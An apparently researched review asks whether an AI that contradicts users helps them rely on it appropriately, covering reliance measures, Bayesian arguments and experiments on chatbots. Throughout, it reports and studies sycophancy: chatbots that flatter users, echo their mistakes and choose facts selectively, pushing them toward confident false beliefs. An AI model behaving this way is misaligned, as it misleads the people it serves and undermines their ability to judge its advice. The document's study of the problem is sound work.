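# Does an AI's willingness to contradict users make them rely on it more appropriately?

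## What appropriate reliance is and what a causal claim about it needs

Appropriate reliance on AI means accepting an AI's advice when the advice is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The idea comes from research on automation, where engineers worried both about operators who followed faulty machines and about operators who ignored good ones. It now applies to many situations in which a person makes the final decision, such as when a doctor reads a scan with an AI's second opinion or someone asks a chatbot for facts.

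Chatbots often agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. One possible remedy is an AI that is more willing to contradict users, either by telling them that a stated belief, answer or plan is wrong or by giving advice that conflicts with it. Such an AI might teach people when to believe it, or it might just make them believe it more, or less, whether or not it is right. Telling these outcomes apart takes care with terms and with an experimental method that leaves out every case in which the AI agrees with the user.

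### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will help in a situation where it could also fail them. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can see directly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A customer who generally trusts the adviser can also reject a particular tip because they think it is wrong.

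Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Discernment is the rate at which a user accepts correct advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. A user who accepts 90% of each relies heavily on the AI but has no discernment.

A person may rely more on a source they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for at least an hour each. The students compared correct and incorrect explanations of electrical engineering problems from human experts and a language model. They found teaching assistants and instructors more credible than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI was unreliable but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would see them asking. One student called AI terrible at maths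 but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning.

Eight students from one discipline cannot show how common this is. The study also relies on students' reports of where they go for help, which don't show whether they accept the answers they get. A student who consults an AI every night may still reject half of what it produces. The general pattern does appear in a larger sample. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* reported on a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of nearly 1,400 Americans, in which 51% said they used AI for research, while 21% said they trusted AI most or almost all of the time.

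Studies that measure trust and reliance in the same people find that the two are only loosely linked. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed these studies and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. More reliable automation also raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores had a moderate correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe mismatches in both directions. In one cross-cultural study they cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgments about equally in response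 to either. They add that many trust scales mix questions about whether the person trusts the system with questions about how capable it is. If users report more or less trust in an AI after it contradicts them, their reliance may not have changed, so it has to be measured separately.

### The answer–advice–answer experiment

Most experiments on reliance borrow a design from research on advice between people. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found a procedure of this kind in 20 of them. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI changed the participant's mind or the participant already agreed with it.

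Schemmer and colleagues ran the experiment with 200 people and hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each and could then revise. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, and they gave no feedback during the main task. They scored behaviour with two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
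- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. On questions with two possible answers, a person who does not hold firm against wrong advice has accepted it, so discernment in these cases is the sum of the two measures minus 1.

In the hotel-review study, participants given plain AI advice switched to it about 30% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and about 28% of the time when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of about 72%). The gap was less than two points, and participants mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the 72% as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong. When the display highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance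 rose to 39% and relative self-reliance hardly moved, so the gap widened to about eight points.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same stubbornness in a much larger body of data. It pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, so their discernment was about 14 points. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, their reluctance to switch meant they missed many correct answers.

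Both ratios count only cases in which the AI's answer differs from the person's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude agreement because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, an observer can't tell whose judgment the person relied on. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same restriction, defining reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that it differs from the person's own.

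This is sensible for a diagnostic aid that produces its verdict without seeing the doctor's opinion. But a chatbot that reads the user's opinion first and always agrees with it produces no cases of either kind, so both denominators are zero and neither ratio can be calculated.

Yet a user whose mistake the AI has confirmed is surely worse off than one whose mistake it has corrected. Whether the first user's case counts as a failure of reliance depends on the definition. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis review, ten follow a traditional view, which classes a wrong initial answer followed by wrong advice and a wrong final answer as overreliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave this case out. The remaining two take what the review calls a dominance view, which concerns technology's power over its users, and class the case as detrimental reliance. A researcher who compares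 a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one on the two ratios alone will miss the sycophantic chatbot's main fault, which is that it confirms users' mistakes. Final accuracy over all questions would show this fault, and confidence ratings taken before and after the advice might too.

### A worked example

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 50 right unaided, an AI gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 40 questions and both are wrong on 10. On another 40, the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right. On the remaining 10, the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. The table shows two groups of users who respond differently to these disagreements, and its last column adds an imaginary user who accepts all of the AI's advice.

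| | Cautious group | Trusting group | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 40) | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Holds firm against wrong advice (of 10) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Right answers in the 50 disagreements | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Discernment | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The trusting group gets eight more answers right than the cautious group, but it is worse at telling good advice from bad. It gains twelve answers where the AI is right and loses four where the AI is wrong. It scores higher only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice in these disagreements. With 50 cases of each kind, the cautious group would get 60 answers right and the trusting group 55. The two groups would score the same if the AI were right in four out of seven disagreements.

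Signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise, separates the two things that differ between the groups. Let H be the rate at which people accept right advice and F the rate at which they accept wrong advice, and let z convert a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here, d′ measures discrimination, and c measures general reluctance to accept advice. The cautious group has a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of 0.26; the trusting group has a d′ of 0.32 and a c of −0.68. Berger and colleagues use this model to show that when the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting advice more readily can raise accuracy without improving discrimination. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same tools to people who check AI-assisted work for errors, and treats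 overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. An AI that contradicts its users could change d′, c, or both, but only an increase in d′ would mean that users had become better at knowing when to believe it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a study of advice from language models, combines the two rates into one number by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. The cautious group scores 1.67 and the trusting group 1.14, the same order as before. But this ratio can be high even for people who accept almost no advice. Someone who accepts 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 2.0, higher than either group, while getting almost no use from the AI. Subtracting the second rate from the first avoids this problem, because that person would then score only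 one percentage point.

### Objections to the measures

All of these scores depend on whether the advice was right, which the person could not see when deciding. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if the AI's errors follow no detectable pattern, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. The person then has no way to tell right advice from wrong, so accepting a wrong answer from the more accurate of the two is bad luck more than bad judgment.

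Guo and colleagues go further and argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. But when researchers sort the errors, they often find that the main loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on the AI too much. The same contradiction can arise in the worked example. A group that accepted 36 of the 40 right pieces of advice and all ten wrong ones would get 76 of 100 answers right, fewer than the AI's 80, yet ten of its 14 errors in the disagreements would count as overreliance.

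They solve this by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and they split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice. If we generously assume that the 100 questions contain enough clues to separate all the right advice from the wrong, an ideal decision-maker could get all 50 disagreements right. The cautious group accepted 23 pieces of advice. An ideal decision-maker limited to 23 would accept only right advice and get 33 disagreements right, so the group lost 17 answers by relying too little and another six by choosing badly. The trusting group accepted 39 pieces, for which the ideal score is 49, so it lost one answer through its overall level of reliance and 14 through poor choices. If contradicting users merely made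 the AI more credible, it could still help both groups, because a user who accepts all the advice gets 40 of the 50 disagreements right. The cautious group could gain up to 13 answers this way and the trusting group up to five.

A more basic complaint is about how researchers measure "calibrated trust", the common name for trust that matches how trustworthy a system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure the two in largely the same way, typically by changing how good the AI is and counting how often people follow it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) instead criticises the use of a single overall self-rating of trust, because calibration is a relation between trust and performance and the rating measures only trust. Methods vary so much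 that results are hard to compare. Simple counts of agreement also do not show whether the AI improves decisions. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and found agreement with the AI as high as 81%, while the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely.

Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable benchmark and a fixed set of goals and options. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly names the shorter path, and the hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. By the usual measures this is a success, because the advice was right and the hiker accepted it. They think a better formula would not fix this problem, and they cite the framework of Guo and colleagues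 as one that works only when the decision problem is already settled.

​The objection is not fatal to experiments with checkable answers, but it limits how far their results carry.

An experiment on whether people accept an AI's correction of a wrong diagnosis is weak evidence about an AI that tells a user not to leave a job. There is no known correct answer to judge the user's choice against, and the conversation may change what the user wants.

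### Four behaviours that look alike

Correcting a user means telling them that an answer they have stated is wrong, and usually offering another. The two ratios fit this case well. They also cover false objections, where the AI contradicts a user who was right.

A warning system flags possible errors, often without supplying an alternative, and otherwise stays silent. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that researchers therefore commonly judge such systems by their misses and false alarms. The silences matter as much as the warnings because a user may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

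When an AI expresses doubt, it is doubting its own answer, not the user's. An AI can agree with a user hesitantly or disagree with complete confidence. If the AI declines to answer, the user has no advice to accept or reject, so neither ratio applies.

A chatbot instructed to be less agreeable may do more of all four at once. If its users then act differently, the experiment cannot show which of the four caused the change.

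### What a causal test must do

To show that willingness to contradict users improves reliance, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to assistants that differ in that willingness. If people choose their own assistant, those who pick a blunt one probably already weigh advice differently from those who pick a flattering one, and that could explain any difference in reliance. The assistants should also match in tone, response length and the quality of their reasons, since these could affect reliance too.

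The AI's accuracy also has to stay fixed, which is difficult. An AI that stops endorsing its users' mistakes becomes more accurate, and people may then do better because they have a better adviser. Even if overall accuracy is held fixed, the reliability of the AI's contradictions can vary. On yes-or-no questions, the number the AI gets right equals the number the user gets right, plus the AI's correct contradictions, minus its false objections. In the worked example, the AI scores 80 out of 100 and contradicts users 50 times, 40 of them correctly. An AI that contradicted users only 30 times, always correctly, could also score 80. So could one that contradicted them 70 times, correctly in 50 cases and wrongly in 20. Because only 71% of that last AI's contradictions are right, users would be sensible to give them less weight.

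An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by separating experience from testing. Participants first use either a reticent or an outspoken AI, and then they all answer the same new questions with the same advice, some of it wrong. Any differences between the groups in the test phase must then come from the earlier experience, but the experimenter still has to ask what that experience gave participants reason to believe.

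Researchers can vary an adviser's agreement rate and accuracy independently, as the second experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) did. When participants received no feedback on who had been right, the trust they reported followed how often an adviser agreed with them, not how accurate the adviser was. If agreement and accuracy had varied together, researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of agreement for an effect of accuracy.

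The test also has to score right and wrong advice separately. If people learn from contradiction when to believe the AI, they should accept less of its wrong advice without accepting less of its right advice, or more of its right advice without accepting more of the wrong. If contradiction only makes the AI seem more or less credible, acceptance of both should rise or fall together. An experiment with only wrong advice cannot distinguish these effects, because people who have become suspicious of everything will also reject the wrong advice. Final accuracy alone is also misleading, because when the AI is usually right, people can score well just by following most of its advice.

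## The case that an AI willing to disagree makes its agreement informative

An AI's agreement is evidence that a user is right only if the AI would probably have disagreed had the user been wrong. Likewise, a friend's praise gives you no reason to think your business plan is good if that friend praises every plan. On this view, a chatbot that contradicts users when they are wrong corrects their mistakes, and it also lets them treat its agreement as a sign that their answer has been checked and held up. The measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would not capture the second benefit because they leave out cases where the AI agrees with the user.

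### How much an agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Take a user who is right on 70% of questions. Let a be the chance that the AI agrees when the user is right, and b the chance that it agrees when the user is wrong. Once the AI has agreed,

P(user is right | AI agrees) = 0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b).

If the AI always agrees, a and b are both 1 and the chance that the user is right stays at 70%. If it agrees in 90% of cases when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong, its agreement raises that chance to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%, and its disagreement lowers it to 0.07 / 0.31, or about 23%. The table adds an AI that objects at random and one that objects too readily.

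| | Agrees when user is right | Agrees when user is wrong | Chance user is right after agreement | Chance user is right after contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 70% | (never contradicts) |
| Objects at random | 69% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Objects selectively | 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |
| Objects too readily | 50% | 20% | 85% | 59% |

The random objector and the selective AI both contradict users in 31% of cases, but users learn nothing from the random objector. The AI that objects too readily contradicts users almost twice as often as the selective one, but its agreement is less informative, and users should usually ignore its objections. The ratio of a to b determines how informative an AI's agreement is. It is 4.5 for the selective AI and 1 for an AI that always agrees or objects at random.

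Agreement can be useful even though it leaves the user's answer unchanged. Suppose a user asks a colleague to check any answer the user is less than 85% sure of. They would have to ask about every answer if the AI always agreed, but can skip the 69% of cases in which the selective AI agrees.

The link between informative agreement and more appropriate reliance is less direct. A user who knows only the selective AI's rates should accept all of its contradictions, since the user's own answer has a 23% chance of being right when the AI contradicts it. Their discernment would then be zero. To do better, they need other information that varies from question to question, most obviously how sure they were of their original answer.

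Suppose that on 500 of 1,000 questions the user is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while on the other 500 they guess between two answers. They get 700 right, as before. The selective AI correctly contradicts 240 wrong answers and falsely objects to 70 right ones. It is eight times as likely to contradict a wrong answer as a right one, so each contradiction divides the user's odds of being right by eight. Odds of nine to one become slightly better than even, and even odds become one to eight, so the user should keep the answers they were sure of and change the guesses it contradicts. They would accept 200 of the 240 correct contradictions (83%) and 25 of the 70 false objections (36%), for a discernment of about 48 points. If the AI objected at random, the user should ignore every objection and would have no discernment.

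This is probably the best version of the claim that contradiction improves reliance, but it has limits. The user's confidence has to be accurate, because they use it to tell good contradictions from bad ones. The user also gets only 5 more answers right out of 1,000 than one who accepts every contradiction (875 compared with 870). Most of the improvement over the original 700 comes from having an accurate adviser.

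The user must also have some idea of the AI's rates of agreement. People reason this way from an early age when they can see an evaluator's track record. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed 86 adults videos of two teachers assessing a child's tracings of shapes. One teacher called all six tracings great, and the other praised only the three good ones. Each teacher then praised a different tracing that the participants could not see, and the participants chose one of the two for a contest. 87% of the adults chose the tracing praised by the selective teacher. Forty children aged four and five faced the same decision about their own tracings, and 72.5% made the same choice.

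A further experiment tested whether people simply value rare praise. It replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the three bad tracings, so that both teachers gave praise equally often. Of 23 four-year-olds, 74% still went with the teacher whose praise matched the quality of the work. But all of these participants could see which of the earlier tracings were good. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer is much less able to judge its record, and an adviser could deliberately build up a good record to exploit their trust.

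### A user who does not know that the AI agrees with everything

A user who mistakes a flattering AI for the selective one will be 91% confident after every agreement but right only 70% of the time. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result for an AI that supplies evidence instead of verdicts. Even an ideal Bayesian user with no bias towards their own opinions goes wrong.

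A user who has seen initial data d₀ believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). They pick one hypothesis, h\*, with probability equal to their belief in it, and tell the chatbot. The chatbot replies with new data, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws d₁ from the true data-generating process, so over many rounds the user's beliefs settle on whichever hypothesis best predicts that process. A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), so it gives examples of what the user would see if h\* were true. The user does not know this and updates as though d₁ came from the true process.

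To see where this leads, average the user's new belief in h over all the guesses they might have stated and all the examples they might have received:

Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × [ Σ over h\* of p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀) ].

The first bracket is Bayes' rule, and the second is the probability that the chatbot produces d₁. The second bracket equals the denominator of the first, because the chatbot picks its examples using the same beliefs that the user uses to interpret them, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum over d₁ of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), which equals p(h | d₀), the belief the user started with.

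Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a false rule A is correct and a 40% chance that the true rule B is. One kind of example turns up 80% of the time under A and 20% under B, so seeing it raises the user's belief in A to 86%, and seeing the other kind lowers it to 27%. An unbiased chatbot mostly gives examples that fit B, and the user's belief in A falls to 39% on average. A sycophantic chatbot mostly gives examples that fit whichever rule the user names. If they name A, their belief in A rises to 74% on average, and if they name B, it falls to 39%. Since they name A 60% of the time, their belief in A averages 60% overall, the same as before they saw any examples.

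As the rounds go on, each user becomes more certain of one rule. Since the average across users cannot move, about 60% of them will end up nearly certain of the false rule and 40% nearly certain of the true one, and all of them will feel that they have learned something.

The proof assumes that the user treats the examples as independent evidence. A user who knew that the chatbot was illustrating their own guess would realize that it would have given the same examples whichever rule was true, and would stay at 60%. A sycophantic AI is therefore no use even to users who understand what it is doing, and it harms those who don't, so both groups have a reason to want an AI that can disagree.

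### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot.

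| Version of the chatbot | How it behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Took sequences of even numbers from a fixed random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave sequences that fit the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Had instructions to validate the user enthusiastically, with none about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave sequences that fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
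| Default | Ran the task with no instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one, whose users were the least likely to find the rule. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences.

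The agreeable chatbot did no worse than the default one, which suggests that flattery was not the main problem. The choice of examples seems to have mattered instead. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but for discovery they counted any difference within about 12 percentage points as equivalent, a margin larger than either group's discovery rate, which was below 9%. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. This cannot explain the main result, because if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule.

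Random examples worked twice as well as examples chosen to prove the user wrong. With about 100 people in each group, a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be chance. The experiment did not test why, but the likely reason is that an example chosen to refute a guess contradicts only what the guess states. If a user thinks the numbers go up by two, the disconfirming chatbot might show 2-8-14. That rules out the guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, so the user can move on to "they go up by the same amount each time". Three different even numbers in random order rise only one time in six, so a random example is usually something like 38-4-16, which breaks assumptions the user never thought to mention.

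The disconfirming chatbot's examples depended on the user's guess just as much as the confirming chatbot's did. Its sequences obeyed the rule, so they carried some information, but its lead over the confirming chatbot (14.1% against 8.4%) was small enough that it could be due to chance. If an AI objected to everything, its objections would carry no information and would leave the user in the earlier example at 70%. The experiment therefore supports an AI that reaches its answer independently of the user's and disagrees whenever the two differ, which is a narrower conclusion than "AI should disagree more".

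This result may not fully carry over to other tasks. Wason's puzzle is close to a worst case for confirming examples, because people tend to guess a narrower version of the true rule, so any example that fits their guess also fits the true rule. The experiment also measured whether participants discovered the rule and how confident they were, not how much they relied on the chatbot. They had no wrong advice to reject, and a 57-point fall in confidence shows that they doubted their own guesses, but not how they would have treated the same chatbot's advice on the next question.

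### Advice that follows the user's first answer

Chatbots in ordinary use do seem to lack this independence. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by importance in a series of survival scenarios. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and then made a final ranking. The researchers scored the participants' rankings and the AI's advice by how closely the top six items matched an expert ranking, with the most weight on the highest places.

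Participants with better first rankings got better advice from the AI. Each extra point in the first ranking's score was associated with about half a point more in the advice's score (coefficient 0.478, 95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.831). First rankings contained on average 2.2 items that the experts would have left out, and the more of these a participant included, the more such items the AI recommended. The final ranking was worse when the AI repeated a larger share of the participant's mistakes.

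Copying a user's answer makes the AI more likely to agree when the user is wrong, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. This most hurts users who started with the worst answers, who had the most to gain from a second opinion. But the AI's advice depended only partly on the users' answers, so it still contained some information they didn't have.

The researchers did not assign people to good or bad first rankings, so those who ranked well may also have asked better questions, which would improve the advice even if the AI copied nothing. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a language model may repeat items just because they are already in the conversation, not to please the user. The reason for the repetition makes little difference to how informative the AI's agreement is, but it matters more for the remedy, because an AI instructed to be blunt could still repeat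 its users' mistakes. Training the users helped only a little. After participants watched a video on how to prompt against sycophancy, the AI was less likely to put their wrong items in the same positions, but it repeated just as many of them.

### Whether users already allow for sycophancy

If people know that chatbots flatter them and discount the flattery, the harm in Batista and Griffiths's proof should mostly disappear. The best evidence that they do comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, from dividing money to forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to a standard chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

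The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone, and it improved accuracy on tasks with correct answers. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected people to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot, for which the gap was 59 points, brought people together less but did not push them significantly apart.

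Conlon and Schwardmann think that users correct for the amount of sycophancy they are used to, and that only an unusual amount misleads them. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The standard chatbot still raised opposing arguments and useful facts, and people converged more when it voiced a larger share of opposing arguments. They may have converged because of what it told them, without correcting for sycophancy. That would support the view that disagreement informs, since even a slanted chatbot was useful to the extent that it raised opposing arguments. No group used a chatbot less sycophantic than the standard one, so the experiment didn't measure how much a franker AI would have added.

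Correcting for a slant is harder when the AI leaves information out. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, had people estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on their side of 100, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew the procedure and had to pass a test on it. Someone who guessed high and had seen 130, 110, 130 and 150 should realise that the two missing numbers are below 100. Counting each as about 70 gives an estimate of 110, whereas averaging only the visible numbers gives 130.

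Many participants ignored the numbers they were not shown. Among those with a consistent way of answering, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, so it seems that many had not thought of them at all. Participants had an exact description of how the computer chose what to show them, which no chatbot user has.

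Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that even perfect reasoning would not fully protect users from sycophancy. They simulated conversations of 100 rounds in which a chatbot flattered the user with some fixed probability and otherwise reported a fact at random, and they counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. This happened far less often to users who suspected sycophancy and estimated its extent as they went along than to users who suspected nothing. But when the chatbot flattered them between 10% and 50% of the time, it still happened to the wary users more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the danger declined because the flattery became obvious. Wary users found it harder to detect flattery from a chatbot limited to true statements than from one that made things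 up, because the truthful chatbot could flatter them just by choosing which facts to mention.

The remaining danger is small in any one conversation. A general result in probability theory implies that an ideal reasoner who starts undecided can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Real users are not ideal reasoners, and a simulation cannot show how much worse they do. Even so, it is risky for a chatbot to disagree only now and then, because its agreement then looks earned when much of it may still be automatic.

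### The argument that AI should challenge its users

Some researchers would go further and make challenge the main purpose of certain AI tools. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Microsoft researcher Sarkar (2024) proposes an AI that acts as a "provocateur" instead of an assistant. It would ask where a report's arguments are weak, what its author has assumed and whether the work is worth doing, rather than write the report itself. Sarkar opens with a history professor who asked a chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and got a bland summary of the consensus. Fact-checking would not improve that answer much, because the question calls for judgement. Sarkar thinks the reader needs help thinking critically about it.

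His evidence comes mainly from education, and none of it concerns reliance on AI advice. Software that periodically asked students questions about what they were reading produced lasting gains in comprehension, and tools that map the structure of an argument have helped students write better essays. He accepts that results from classrooms may not carry over to professional work and that constant criticism would frustrate users.

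Sarkar's argument also differs from the Bayesian one because it relies on the user to do the checking. A good question can therefore help a user who was right as well as one who was wrong. Even a random objection could be useful if it made someone reread a contract and find a mistake. But an AI that criticises everything gives no sign of which work is bad, and it can't reassure anyone by agreeing because it never agrees. An AI meant both to provoke thought and to inform its users would have to make clear when it is only raising a question and when it thinks they are wrong.

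## The case that disagreement changes how credible the AI seems and little else

People who ask an AI for help usually can't tell how often it agrees with wrong answers, but they can notice whether it agrees with them, how sure it sounds and how it speaks to them. The rival view is that they use these cues to form a general opinion of the AI and apply it to whatever the AI tells them next. If so, an AI that contradicts them will seem more or less credible, and they will accept more or less of its advice, whether or not that advice is right.

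The idea draws on research on persuasion. Chaiken (1980) contrasted a systematic view, in which people weigh a message's arguments in detail, with a heuristic view, in which they rely on easier cues, such as who is speaking.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Naive realism, as psychologists call it, is one reason to expect an AI to seem less credible when it contradicts users. People tend to think they see the world as it is, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is uninformed or biased. They seem to judge chatbots the same way. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

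Even a person free of this bias would have grounds for judging an adviser by agreement. Suppose the person is right on a yes-or-no question with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The person can therefore rank the two advisers by how often each one agrees, without learning the correct answers.

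A gap of eight points is easy to miss, but it widens on questions the person knows well. If they are right 95% of the time, the two advisers agree with them on 77% and 59% of questions. It therefore makes sense to judge an adviser by whether they agree with the answers you are surest of, which *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* calls the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If you are 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right, and your opinion of them should fall, though it should hardly change if you are only 55% sure.

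The method fails when the adviser's errors are related to the person's own. In that study's third experiment, people judged which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, with advice from three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with them equally often. One adviser agreed mostly when participants were sure of their answers, another agreed mostly when they were unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on their confidence. The 23 participants who received no feedback were swayed more by the first adviser than by the third. The 25 who heard a tone after each mistake were swayed least by the first adviser, who tended to agree when they least needed it. The groups were small, and the first adviser's greater influence than the second's in the no-feedback group could be due to chance.

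### Lu and Yin's experiments

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge an AI the same way. Participants recruited online read 22 facts about a real speed date and predicted whether one person wanted to meet the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. They never learned which predictions were correct, but they earned a $1 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen question was correct.

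The first experiment had 301 participants and two phases. For the first phase, Lu and Yin used a pilot study to pick 20 questions that people felt sure about and at least 80% answered the same way. The majority was right on 14 of them. They then wrote the predictions of three models by hand. Each model was 70% accurate, but one agreed with the majority on 40% of the questions, one on 70% and one on 100%. Each participant saw one model.

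| Model's agreement with the majority | Agreed when the majority was right (of 14) | Agreed when the majority was wrong (of 6) | Model's right answers (of 20) | Chance the majority was right when the model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 14 | 79% |
| 100% | 14 | 6 | 14 | 70% |

In the second phase, everyone answered the same ten questions, which pilot participants had found hard, and saw the same predictions, which were again 70% accurate, so any difference between the groups came from the first phase. People who had seen more agreement relied on the model more. When its prediction differed from their first answer, those who had used the most agreeable model switched more often than those who had used the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). They also rated the model as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable.

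This result is more troubling in light of the table's last column. By the Bayesian account, the model that agreed least was the most useful, because when it agreed, the majority answer was certain to be right. The model that always agreed gave no information about which answers were wrong. Participants had no way to see this difference, and they relied most on the model that always agreed and least on the one that agreed least.

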